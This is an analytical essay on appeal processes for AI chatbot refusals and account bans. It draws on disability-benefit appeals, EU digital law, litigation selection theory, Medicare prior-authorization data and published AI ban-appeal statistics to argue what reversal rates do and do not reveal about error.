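The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online services moderate content, makes a similar compromise for published reports. Under the text the Council of the EU adopted, a very large service may leave out details of its risk assessments and audits that would create serious security weaknesses. It must still send regulators the complete reports and explain what it removed.

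The notice should come from the system's record of the decision. A chatbot may not have access to information about which filter blocked the request, and a plausible but wrong explanation could lead the user to appeal on the wrong grounds. Each notice also needs a reference number so that a reviewer can find the record. Companies that build on the API should have to pass the category and the number on to their customers, who otherwise may never learn that they can appeal.

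### Access during an appeal

*Goldberg* required welfare payments to continue until the hearing. Eldridge's disability payments stopped before his, though he would have received back pay if he had won. The Court feared that if disability payments continued, most people would appeal just to keep them, and that the agency would recover little of what it overpaid. Since 1983, Congress has let people whose disability benefits are stopped on medical grounds keep receiving them until a judge rules, though they may have to repay the money if they lose.

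A refused answer doesn't fit either arrangement. If the company releases it during the appeal, the user has everything they asked for, and a later ruling can't take the knowledge back. The refusal therefore has to stand until someone decides the appeal. There is also no equivalent of back pay. The company can refund a charge, but an answer that arrives after a student's exam is too late to help with it. Only a quick decision prevents that loss, so speed matters more here than in the benefits system. In the meantime, an answer from a weaker model is a reasonable substitute when the subject allows it.

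Bans leave more room for temporary access during an appeal. A banned firm could keep a limited service running for its existing customers, with the disputed uses switched off and closer monitoring, or at least download its files. But if every appeal restored full access, most banned fraudsters would file one. Temporary access makes most sense for accounts with a long, clean history, and when the company can block the alleged violation separately. The company should not give temporary access to users it suspects of planning violence.

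### Clearance in advance

Even a good appeal process is a nuisance for people whose ordinary work sets off the filters. If a security researcher appealed ten blocks a week and each review took five minutes, reviewers would spend about 43 hours a year on that person's appeals. In most of them, they would be deciding again whether the researcher can be trusted with this kind of work. Verified access lets the company decide that once, by checking who the applicant is and what they do. It then relaxes particular filters on that account, as Anthropic does for some cybersecurity and biology work.

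The evidence will differ between the two fields. A biologist usually has an employer who can confirm the project and its safety approvals. Many good security researchers work alone, but they may have a record of responsibly reporting flaws, or written permission from the owner of the system they are testing. If a programme accepts only letters from large institutions, independent researchers will have to keep appealing.

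Rejecting an application for clearance does more damage than refusing one request, because it affects everything the person asks afterwards. Rejected applicants should get reasons and a human review. The company needs to limit what each clearance covers, renew it periodically and monitor for misuse, since a thief who takes over a cleared account gets its privileges.

Verified access doesn't help a patient who asks what a lab result means. The patient shouldn't have to prove their identity to get an answer that the policy already allows. A company that relies on verified access to fix wrongful refusals may put off narrowing filters that are too broad.

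### What the law requires

No law clearly gives users a right to appeal a single refused prompt. The EU comes closest, but its rules are much firmer on bans and on the removal of material users have published.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A hosting service must give reasons when it restricts a user's material, payments, access or account because something the user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. The reasons must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. They must also be specific enough for the user to do so.

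Article 20 adds a right to complain, but only against online platforms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes platforms as hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, as social networks and app stores do. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge. They must reverse any decision that a complaint shows to be unfounded, give reasons for their ruling, and tell users about outside dispute bodies. They can't leave the ruling entirely to software.

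Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for only 30 days by default. A company that gave users six months to appeal a refusal would have to store blocked conversations for longer, which would reduce privacy somewhat, or judge late appeals without them.

ChatGPT combines several kinds of service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the chat itself, web search, a developer forum and a public catalogue of GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build. It states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without listing them. Based on the wording of the two articles, the likely position is this:

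| Decision | Reasons under Article 17 | Complaint under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an answer in a private chat | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Refusing a web search | Unsettled | Probably not |
| Removing a GPT from the public catalogue | Very likely | Very likely |
| Deleting a post on the developer forum | Very likely | Very likely |
| Banning an account over what the user wrote | Likely | Likely if the ban also covers public features |

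The first row depends on two disputed points: whether a private chat counts as hosting, and whether blocking one answer suspends the service "in part". On the first, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and custom GPTs. On the second, OpenAI lists even warnings to users under suspension of service in its report, which suggests a broad reading, but a company's choice of reporting category doesn't determine how the law applies.

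On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a label for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page puts the average for ChatGPT search at about 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) lists in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. They include risk assessments, yearly independent audits, data access for researchers and twice-yearly reports on content moderation, but not a right of appeal for individual users.

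The designation may not cover ordinary conversation. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the new duties, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks as a "related system", and they leave open whether the Commission will ever designate it separately. Even if the Commission did, a user whose request was refused would gain a right to complain only if the chat function counted as an online platform.

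Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and the company relies on a contract or their consent to automate it. An automated ban that ends a freelancer's income might qualify, but a refusal to write a limerick would not. The regulation protects individuals, so an incorporated firm couldn't use this right on its own behalf.

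Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system, in areas such as hiring and credit. The Act's rules for high-risk systems are still being phased in. The right could help someone whose job application an employer rejected on an AI system's advice, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot's refusal to write a cover letter. It also doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision.

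## Who appeals and who does not

A right to appeal helps only the people who use it, and most people don't. Those who do appeal are not a random sample, so their cases can give a distorted picture of the rest. This selection effect begins when each refused user decides whether to appeal.

### When appealing is worth the trouble

A user has reason to appeal when

*q* × *V* > *c*

Here *q* is the user's estimate of the chance that a reviewer will reverse the refusal, *V* is how much more the user would gain from winning than from the next best option, and *c* is the burden of appealing, including time and annoyance. If a reworded prompt or a competitor's chatbot gives nearly the same answer within a minute, *V* is close to zero, however wrong the refusal was.

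Suppose two users are wrongly refused, and each has an 80% chance of winning an appeal. (These figures are invented, as are all those for AI refusals in this section.) A programmer who would lose $200 of work has an expected return of $160 from appealing, so it is worth spending $5 worth of time on the form. A user who wanted a limerick worth $1 has an expected return of 80 cents, so the same form isn't worth filling in.

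A user's estimate of *q* can also be badly wrong. Someone who has never read the policy may assume the filter was right. Users who don't know they can appeal won't make the calculation at all.

### How appeals can sort errors from correct decisions

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, based an argument for appeals courts on this private choice. People who lose a case often have information about whether the court made a mistake. If they decide whether to appeal, the legal system can use that information and the higher court has to hear only some cases, whereas making every trial more accurate would add to the cost of every case.

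The cleanest version of the argument appears in Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (1996). Let *W* be the expected return from appealing a wrong decision and *N* the expected return from appealing a correct one. If

*W* > *c* > *N*

then people appeal all the wrong decisions and none of the correct ones. Suppose winning is worth $100 to everybody, and the chance of winning is 80% for a wrong decision and 5% for a correct one. Then *W* is $80 and *N* is $5, and any cost between the two sorts the cases perfectly. If appealing costs only $2, everyone appeals, but a $10 fee restores the sorting. If it costs $90, nobody appeals, and a $40 subsidy restores it.

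Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that this sorting would not last. If only the wrongly treated appeal, a judge who knows this can reverse every appealed decision without reading the file. Once litigants notice, everyone who loses will appeal. Shavell answered that the rules should forbid judges to treat the filing of an appeal as evidence. He asked teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that a judge who cited it would be acting improperly. Schwartz had already argued that such a rule wouldn't work, because a rational judge would still infer from the appeal that the decision was wrong.

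A reviewer who handles hundreds of AI refusals a day and finds that nine in ten coding appeals are justified may start to approve them all. A company can check for this more easily than a court can, by adding some refusals it knows to be correct to the reviewer's queue.

Even when the sorting works, people may appeal too often or too rarely. In an example from *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010), an appeal costs the appellant $40,000, and $100,000 in total with the opponent's and the court's expenses. A reversal is worth $250,000. The appellant gains from appealing whenever the chance of winning exceeds 16%, but society gains only if it exceeds 40%, so people appeal too often. But a reversal that clarifies the law or improves later decisions also benefits people outside the case, and the appellant has little reason to consider that benefit.

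The same is true of an appeal that gets a filter fixed. If the fix saves 10,000 other users $1 each, the person who files the appeal may still gain only $1.

### Why refusals break the sorting

The $100 example works because winning is worth the same to everyone. Shavell's 1995 article discusses differences among litigants, but users of an AI service can differ so much that the order of *W* and *N* reverses.

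| User | Refusal | Chance of reversal | Value of winning | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick writer | Wrongful | 80% | $1 | $0.80 |
| Programmer | Wrongful | 80% | $200 | $160 |
| Idly curious user | Correct | 5% | $1 | $0.05 |
| Determined misuser | Correct | 5% | $2,000 | $100 |

If appealing costs $5, the programmer and the misuser appeal and the other two don't. No fee or subsidy can fix this. A fee that raised the cost above $100 would stop the misuser, but it would also stop nearly every ordinary user with a good case. A subsidy large enough to get the limerick writer to appeal would give the misuser even more reason to appeal.

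A misuser can also appeal repeatedly. If reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of correct refusals, and their mistakes are independent, someone who files the same appeal from 20 accounts has a 64% chance of winning at least once. Reviewers therefore need to recognise repeat users and also identical requests from different accounts.

Competing services make the imbalance worse, because people with ordinary questions switch to them instead of appealing. The people with the most reason to appeal are those whose requests every good model refuses. They include virologists with legitimate projects and people who want to hurt someone.

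An account ban usually harms the user far more than a single refusal does, so even someone with a weak case has good reason to appeal. The appeal rate should therefore be much higher for bans.

### What lawsuits show about selection

The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein showed in 1984 why the lawsuits that reach trial aren't representative of all disputes. Their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's behaviour was from the legal standard (Klerman and Lee, 2025, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*). The defendant loses on one side of the standard and wins on the other. Both parties know the standard, but each can only estimate where the dispute lies.

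They go to trial if they disagree enough about the plaintiff's chances:

*P*(plaintiff's estimate) − *P*(defendant's estimate) > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

*C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the sum in dispute. If a trial costs $20,000 more than settling and the dispute is over $100,000, the two sides' estimates have to differ by more than 20 percentage points.

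Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, and the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence. The plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees a 16% chance of losing, so this 34-point gap leads them to trial. If both estimates move two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour, those chances fall to about 2.2% and 0.1%. Both sides now expect the plaintiff to lose, almost certainly, and they settle. Close cases are therefore overrepresented at trial. If both sides could predict outcomes almost perfectly, only the very closest cases would go to trial, and plaintiffs would win about half of them whatever the law was.

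The prediction of a 50% win rate is the best-known part of the theory, but also the weakest. Klerman and Lee report that most other models of litigation don't support it and that empirical support is modest. But nearly all models and most of the evidence confirm that cases that go to trial differ from those that settle.

The direction of the difference varies, however. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed the files of American medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't, so the trials made doctors look better than the full set of claims would have. Klerman found the opposite in thirteenth-century private criminal prosecutions. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82% of the cases that hadn't settled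 and 37% of those that had.

Users and AI companies don't bargain over refusals, so there is no particular reason to expect reviewers to reverse half of the refusals that users appeal. The closest they come to a settlement is when the user rephrases, accepts the weaker model's answer or leaves. Users may therefore never appeal some of the most obvious mistakes. A block on the word "Hello" is plainly wrong, but the user may get past it by opening a new conversation.

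### Who drops out of benefit appeals

Disability claimants have much more at stake than most refused users, and many of them still give up. *The Welfare State and Mass Justice* (Dixon, 1972) reports how many US Social Security disability cases officials decided at each stage in the 1971 fiscal year. After a first denial, claimants who kept losing could ask for a reconsideration, then a hearing, then go to the agency's Appeals Council and finally to court.

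| Stage | Cases decided | Allowed | Denied | Cases at the next stage, as a share of these denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 953,000 | 395,000 (41%) | 558,000 | 23% |
| Reconsideration | 128,000 | 48,000 (38%) | 80,000 | 46% |
| Hearing | 37,000 | 16,000 (43%) | 21,000 | 7% |

The last percentage compares court cases filed in the 1971 calendar year with hearing denials and leaves out the Appeals Council. These figures cover the cases officials handled in one year rather than one group of claimants over time, and many of the reconsiderations concerned denials from the year before. Still, they show that most people dropped out at the first opportunity to appeal. Reconsiderations and hearings together produced 64,000 allowances, about 11% of the number of first denials that year.

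Some claimants who didn't appeal were right not to. About 194,000 of the denials were technical, for example because the claimant hadn't worked long enough to be insured, and a claimant can't do much about that. Without those denials, reconsiderations amount to 35% of denials. But officials reversed more than a third of the denials they reconsidered, so it is hard to believe that nearly all the other claimants who didn't appeal had bad cases.

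The programme still has these stages, but reconsideration has become harder to win. In the early 2020s it reversed only about one denial in seven, while judges still allowed roughly half of the claims that reached them. A claimant who gives up after the second refusal, thinking the case is hopeless, will leave just before the stage with the best odds. Patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of US health insurance for older people, contest only about one denial in ten.

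Dixon also points out that only denials go on to higher levels of appeal. Nobody appeals a benefit they wrongly received, and nobody will appeal when an AI service wrongly answers a dangerous request.

The UK has a similar obstacle in Personal Independence Payment, a benefit that helps people with the extra costs of a disability. Since 2013, claimants who disagree with a decision have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions for a "mandatory reconsideration" before they can go to an independent tribunal. In the department's figures for decisions since 2018, roughly a fifth of first decisions went to reconsideration and fewer than a tenth to a tribunal appeal. The tribunal has found for the claimant in about two-thirds of the cases it hears. Claimants who stopped before the tribunal might have won less often, because those who carried on may have had stronger cases. But the department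 makes both the first decision and the reconsideration, so a claimant who stops there never gets an independent opinion.

Extra hassle doesn't reliably discourage the people with the weakest claims. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied closures of Social Security field offices, where people get help with disability applications. They compared areas that had lost an office with areas that would lose one later. After a closure, the number of disability recipients in the surrounding area fell by about 16%. Awards fell by more than applications, so the people who gave up were more likely than other applicants to have qualified. Many of them had little education and moderately severe conditions. The study covers first applications, but filing an appeal takes many of the same skills.

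Legal help might fill the gap, though its effect is hard to measure. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that judges allowed disability claims nearly three times as often when the claimant had a representative. But lawyers who are paid only if they win have an incentive to choose strong cases, and statistical controls may not capture everything a lawyer sees in a file.

James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak avoided this problem in a 2012 study by randomly choosing which people in unemployment benefit appeals were offered help from a Harvard student clinic. The offer had no detectable effect on who won, and it delayed the decisions. Many people in the comparison group found help elsewhere, so the trial doesn't show that representation is useless.

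Representation can also help separate strong claims from weak ones. Hilary Hoynes, Nicole Maestas and Alexander Strand found in 2022 that representatives who joined a disability claim at the start won earlier awards for people who would otherwise have succeeded only on appeal, and discouraged appeals that had little chance. A refusal notice that quotes the rule could give a little of the same help to an AI user who will never hire a lawyer.

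### Property taxes and school places

Property taxes show how much the size of the stakes can influence who appeals. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examined 3.7 million yearly home assessments from 2021 to 2024 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assesses each home's value to calculate its tax, and owners can appeal.

Homeowners appealed 13% of the time. If one home's assessed value was about 2.7 times another's, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. Among those who appealed, the owner of the higher-valued home was also 23 percentage points more likely to get a reduction.

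The model of *q*, *V* and *c* explains much of this. At Chicago's tax rate of about 1.7%, removing a 10% over-assessment saves around $340 a year on a $200,000 home and $920 on a $543,000 home, though the form is the same for both. But the county had tended to over-assess the cheaper homes relative to their sale prices, so the owners most likely to be over-assessed had the least money to gain by appealing.

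The pattern for race is different. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to appeal. Those who did appeal were less likely to use a professional, yet they won somewhat more often and got larger reductions. Perhaps they appealed only when the error was obvious, but Liu is cautious about this explanation because the data don't show how many of the owners who didn't appeal had been over-assessed.

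Improving the first assessment helped owners of cheap homes more than their appeals did. In 2021 the county introduced a better valuation model in Chicago, which removed about half of the bias against these owners, including those who would never have appealed. The improvement was the same size whether Liu measured it before or after appeals.

A laboratory experiment tested more directly whether people aim their appeals at cases they can win. In *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026), 1,022 participants competed for places at imaginary schools and earned more for a place at a school they preferred. After a computer assigned the places, some groups could appeal against rejections by completing a short typing task.

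Under the strict appeal rule, an appeal succeeded only if the school had accepted someone with lower priority than the person appealing. The researchers used two ways of assigning places, only one of which ever made that mistake. Participants knew everyone's priorities and had passed a comprehension test, so they had far better information than most chatbot users.

With the method that made mistakes, participants filed 166 of the 233 appeals that were certain to succeed and would have improved their result. They did not file the other 29%, but they did file 465 appeals that had no chance. With the method that made no mistakes, no appeal could succeed, yet participants filed 1,083 of a possible 1,845, or 59%.

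Appeals were somewhat targeted. Participants were 7 percentage points more likely to appeal a rejection if they had a valid priority claim. But disappointment mattered more. Those without any place were 51 points more likely to file at least one appeal than those who had their favourite school. The typing task required to appeal took little effort and the prizes were small, so people may choose more carefully when an appeal takes hours.

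Suppose 71% of wrongly refused users and 59% of correctly refused users appealed. If 20% of all refusals were wrong, only 23% of the appealed refusals would be wrong. Reviewers would therefore find errors only slightly more often among appeals than in a random sample of refusals.

### One million refusals

The published figures can reveal little even when the sorting works fairly well, as a larger example shows. An AI service makes 1,000,000 refusals, of which 200,000 are wrongful. Wrongly refused users appeal 4% of the time, and correctly refused users appeal 1% of the time. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful refusals they see and mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct ones.

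Each group files 8,000 appeals. Reviewers reverse 6,400 wrongful refusals and 400 correct ones. The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is therefore 42.5% (6,800 of 16,000). The conceded share, the share of all refusals that are reversed, is 0.68%.

Engineers then improve the filter and halve the number of wrongful refusals. Total refusals stay at one million because the filter also catches more violations. Most of the mistakes they removed were trivial, so the remaining ones affect people with more at stake, who appeal 8% of the time. The appeal rate among correctly refused users falls slightly to 0.89%.

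| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Correct refusals | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Appeals from wrongly refused users | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals from correctly refused users | 8,000 | about 8,000 |
| Reversals | 6,800 | about 6,800 |
| Overall appeal rate | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Reversal rate | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrongly refused users who get no reversal | 193,600 | 93,600 |

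The company has spared 100,000 people a wrongful refusal, but its published appeal figures haven't changed. A filter could also become twice as bad without changing the figures, as long as the people it newly harmed rarely appealed.

Knowing how accurate the reviewers are isn't enough to work out what share of refusals is wrongful. An outsider who knew the 80% and the 5% could calculate that 8,000 appeals concerned wrongful refusals and 8,000 concerned correct ones, but would know nothing about the other 984,000 refusals. The wrongful share could be anywhere from 0.8%, if every wrongly refused user appealed, to 99.2%, if every correctly refused user did.

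Klerman and Lee are more hopeful about court cases. They show that, under plausible assumptions about the underlying disputes, differences in win rates between judges or over time can reveal something about the law. A company could make similar comparisons if it had good reason to think that the same kinds of users were appealing at the same rates. In this example they weren't, and readers couldn't have learned that from the published figures.

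### Making it cheaper to appeal

A company has little influence over how much users value an answer, but it controls most of what makes appealing burdensome. Which users benefit depends on which burdens it reduces.

| Change | Whom it would reach | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A review button in the refusal notice, with the conversation attached | Casual users with little at stake | Customers of API products that don't pass the notice on |
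| A notice that quotes the rule | Users who assumed the refusal was correct | Users who don't know they got a weaker answer |
| No written argument required, and help in the user's language | People who find forms or formal writing difficult | People whose case depends on facts outside the conversation |
| Appeals that a developer can file in batches | Customers of products built on the API | Customers whose developer doesn't bother |
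| A quick first look before a full review | Users who are unsure of their chances | Users whose case looks weak until someone studies it |
| Applying each ruling to similar refusals | People who never appeal | People whose kind of refusal nobody appeals |

The button would probably bring in the most people, including some without good cases. Suppose that in the original example it raised the appeal rate from 4% to 20% among the wrongly refused and from 1% to 8% among the rest. Appeals would rise from 16,000 to 104,000. Reviewers would correct 32,000 wrongful refusals instead of 6,400, but would also release 3,200 forbidden answers instead of 400. The reversal rate would fall from 42.5% to 34%, so a company that used it to judge its appeals process might think the button had made the process worse. At five minutes each, the reviews would take one person just over four years instead of about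 33 weeks.

A quick preliminary look could handle much of this work. In an example from Shavell's 2010 article, a full appeal costs $100,000 and a preliminary look costs $20,000. The preliminary look shows whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%, and only the 90% cases go on to a full appeal. If a reversal is worth $250,000, a case that starts with a 50% chance is worth an average of $25,000 after costs when it goes straight to a full appeal, and $42,500 when it gets a preliminary look first.

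Shavell calculates that people should drop cases with less than a 23% chance of success, ask for a preliminary look between 23% and 69%, and go straight to a full appeal above that. He would let appellants choose between the two routes because only they know how strong their case seemed at the start. He found no legal system that offers both.

For coding sessions, the automatic recheck by a slower classifier could serve as this first look. A banned firm that already has proof that its access key was stolen should be able to go straight to a person.

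People other than the user could also help with appeals. A developer whose product triggers 500 similar blocks a week has far more reason to contest them than any one customer does, and can collect examples that show a pattern, which a single appeal can't. Schools and patient groups could do the same if the company accepted appeals from them.

Even with these measures, most people will not contest a trivial refusal, and they should not have to. When an appeal exposes a fault in the filter, the company can search its recent records for refusals with the same cause, correct the fault, and tell the affected users that they can ask again. The limerick writer would then benefit from the programmer's appeal, much as owners of cheap homes in Chicago benefited from a better valuation model without filing anything.

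## What reversal rates show about error

The Supreme Court's ruling against George Eldridge gives three figures for how often officials reversed disability denials in the same programme: 58.6%, 12.2% and 3.3%. Outside groups supporting Eldridge cited the 58.6% figure as evidence that the agency made too many mistakes to be allowed to stop benefits without a hearing. Powell, writing for the Court, responded with the two lower figures.

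### Three rates from one programme

The figures differ in whether they include reversals at reconsideration, the first stage of appeal, and in what they divide by.

| Figure | Reversals counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | Those that came after a failed reconsideration | Appeals against failed reconsiderations |
| 12.2% | All reversals, at any stage | All denials |
| 3.3% | Those that came after a failed reconsideration | All denials |

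Officials eventually reverse 122 of every 1,000 denials. Roughly three-quarters of those reversals come at reconsideration, which leaves 33 for the later stages. If the three figures cover the same cases, and those 33 people are 58.6% of everyone who carried on after losing a reconsideration, then only about 56 people carried on.

The 58.6% is the relevant figure for someone who has just lost a reconsideration and is deciding whether to continue. The 3.3% is mainly relevant to delay. Half of all reconsiderations took two months or less, while a hearing took most of a year, so the people in the 3.3% went without money for longest.

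The 12.2% is a conceded share. It is the "overall rate of error", as the Court called it, only if officials were right about everyone who didn't appeal.

The Court also doubted that every reversal meant a mistake. Recipients could add evidence at any stage, and doctors carried out fresh examinations in 30% to 40% of the appealed cases in fiscal 1973. If a new X-ray reveals a condition that the file didn't mention, the reversal doesn't show that the first official misread the file. If new evidence explained 40% of the reversals, the share of denials reversed because of official mistakes would fall from 12.2% to 7.3%. The Court wrote that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of fairness and treated the figures as relevant but not decisive.

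### The limits on the wrongful share

Appeal figures do put limits on the wrongful share, though the limits are usually very far apart. Let *a* be the appeal rate and *v* the reversal rate, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. Every refusal then belongs to one of three groups:

- The user appealed and won. This group is *a* × *v* of all refusals, and all of them were wrongful.
- The user appealed and lost. This group is *a* × (1 − *v*), and all of them were correct.
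- The user didn't appeal. This group is 1 − *a*, and nobody knows how many were wrongful.

If every refusal in the last group was correct, the wrongful share is just *av*. If every one was wrongful, it is everything except the appeals that users lost. So

*av* ≤ wrongful share ≤ 1 − *a*(1 − *v*)

The distance between the two limits is 1 − *a*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate moves the whole range upwards but doesn't narrow it.

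Medicare Advantage shows how wide the range can be. Its private insurers require advance approval, called prior authorization, for many treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a US health-policy organisation, insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials that came back to them. The limits are therefore

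0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3% and 1 − (0.115 × 0.193) = 97.8%

Insurers overturned about 380,000 denials and upheld about 90,000, so roughly four-fifths of appealed denials were reversed. Another 3.6 million went unappealed. The same share of all denials would be wrong only if the unappealed ones were as weak as the appealed ones, and doctors who have to choose which denials to fight will presumably pick the ones they expect to win.

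Even the 9.3% depends on the assumption about reviewers. KFF notes that an overturned denial may mean only that the first request lacked the required documents. If missing documents explained half of the overturned denials, the limits would fall to 4.6% and 93.1%, though appeals that insurers wrongly rejected would push the upper limit back up. The count of overturned denials also includes partial wins, such as when an insurer first approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions and then approves 12 on appeal.

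Ranking problems by their reversal rates can also be misleading. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires advance approval for only a few kinds of service, and KFF's figures for fiscal 2022 allow the same calculation for each.

| Service | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Conceded share | Limits on the wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% to 85.6% |
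| Some hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% to 94.9% |
| Some medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% to 99.5% |

Equipment has by far the highest reversal rate and the lowest conceded share. A manager would investigate equipment first if ranking the services by reversal rate, but ambulances first if ranking them by conceded share. Either choice could be right, because the three ranges overlap almost completely. An AI company that compares its cybersecurity and biology filters by reversal rate will have the same difficulty.

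### When the definition changes

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a reversal rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025, down from 80.7% the previous year. Insurers may have become stricter on appeal, but the drop is weak evidence of that because so much else changed between the two analyses.

| | 2024 figure | 2025 figure |
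|---|---|---|
| Source | Data that insurers file with the Medicare agency | Percentages that insurers post on their own websites |
| Insurers | The whole programme | Six large insurers, with 69% of members |
| Requests | Standard and urgent | Standard only |
| Appeals | To the insurer | All levels, including outside review |
| Averaging | Each appeal counts equally | Each insurer counts according to its membership |

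The last row may matter most. In an invented example, one insurer has nine million members and overturns 40% of its 1,000 appeals, while another has one million members and overturns 90% of its 9,000. The reversal rate across all appeals is 85%, but the average of the two insurers' rates, weighted by membership, is 45%.

Something like this may have happened here. Kaiser overturned 40% of appealed denials in 2025, while Centene overturned more than 90%. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, so weighting the average by membership gives Kaiser more influence than weighting it by number of appeals would.

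Nobody can calculate a conceded share for 2025, because the rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none. The Medicare agency has proposed requiring insurers to publish the counts as well.

KFF also found lower reversal rates in Medicaid managed care (47%), which covers people on low incomes, and on the federal marketplace for individual health insurance (43%). The lower rates don't necessarily mean that these insurers made better first decisions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look harder at the first appeal. A high reversal rate can therefore result from a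 good appeals process as well as from careless denials.

### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic publishes the counts that insurers can leave out, but for account bans rather than refusals. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The three rates below are calculated from these rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Conceded share |
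|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold while reversals grew 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes a company that lost more than 60 accounts in April 2026, apparently because of a false positive, and got them back. One faulty rule can produce a cluster of justified appeals like that. But there are several other possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

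The reversal rate could have risen because the mix of bans changed, even if the older kinds of ban were as accurate as before. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and automatically deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. Software that guesses ages will sometimes mistake adults for minors, and those adults can prove their age with a passport. If half of appeals against age bans succeeded and all others still succeeded 3.3% of the time, age bans would need to make up only about 16% of appeals to produce the new rate. The 50% figure is invented, and Anthropic doesn't break its figures down by reason for the ban.

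Some appeals succeed because the reviewer sees new evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* notes that staff can consult identity records when they review an appeal. If an adult banned as underage proves their age with a passport, the ban was wrong, but nobody had seen the passport when the software imposed the ban. This counts as an error when measuring harm to users, but when measuring how well the company judged the evidence it had, it is closer to a disability denial overturned because of a new X-ray.

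Until mid-2025, Anthropic's reports described its bans as enforcement of its usage policy. The next report added its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. This change can't explain the jump in the reversal rate by itself, because the rate was only 3.3% in the first period with the wider wording.

Reviewers may have become more lenient, or better at spotting mistakes they used to miss. The people appealing may also have had stronger cases than before, even though the appeal rate barely changed.

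The counts are by calendar period, so some of the 42,000 reversals may concern bans from 2025. A backlog is unlikely to explain most of the rise, though. At the old rate, 398,000 appeals would have produced about 13,000 reversals. For a backlog to account for the other 29,000, more than half of all appeals from the previous six months would have had to be still waiting in January and then succeed. Delay could also make the reversal rate look too low. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* warns of slow replies, and if reviewers had decided only 250,000 of the appeals by the end of June, the reversal rate among those was nearly 17%.

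A company may also correct mistakes without any appeal. OpenAI said on its status page that a fault had incorrectly suspended some accounts and that it was restoring them. If a company leaves such restorations out of its appeal statistics, the statistics may omit the wrongful bans from even its worst day.

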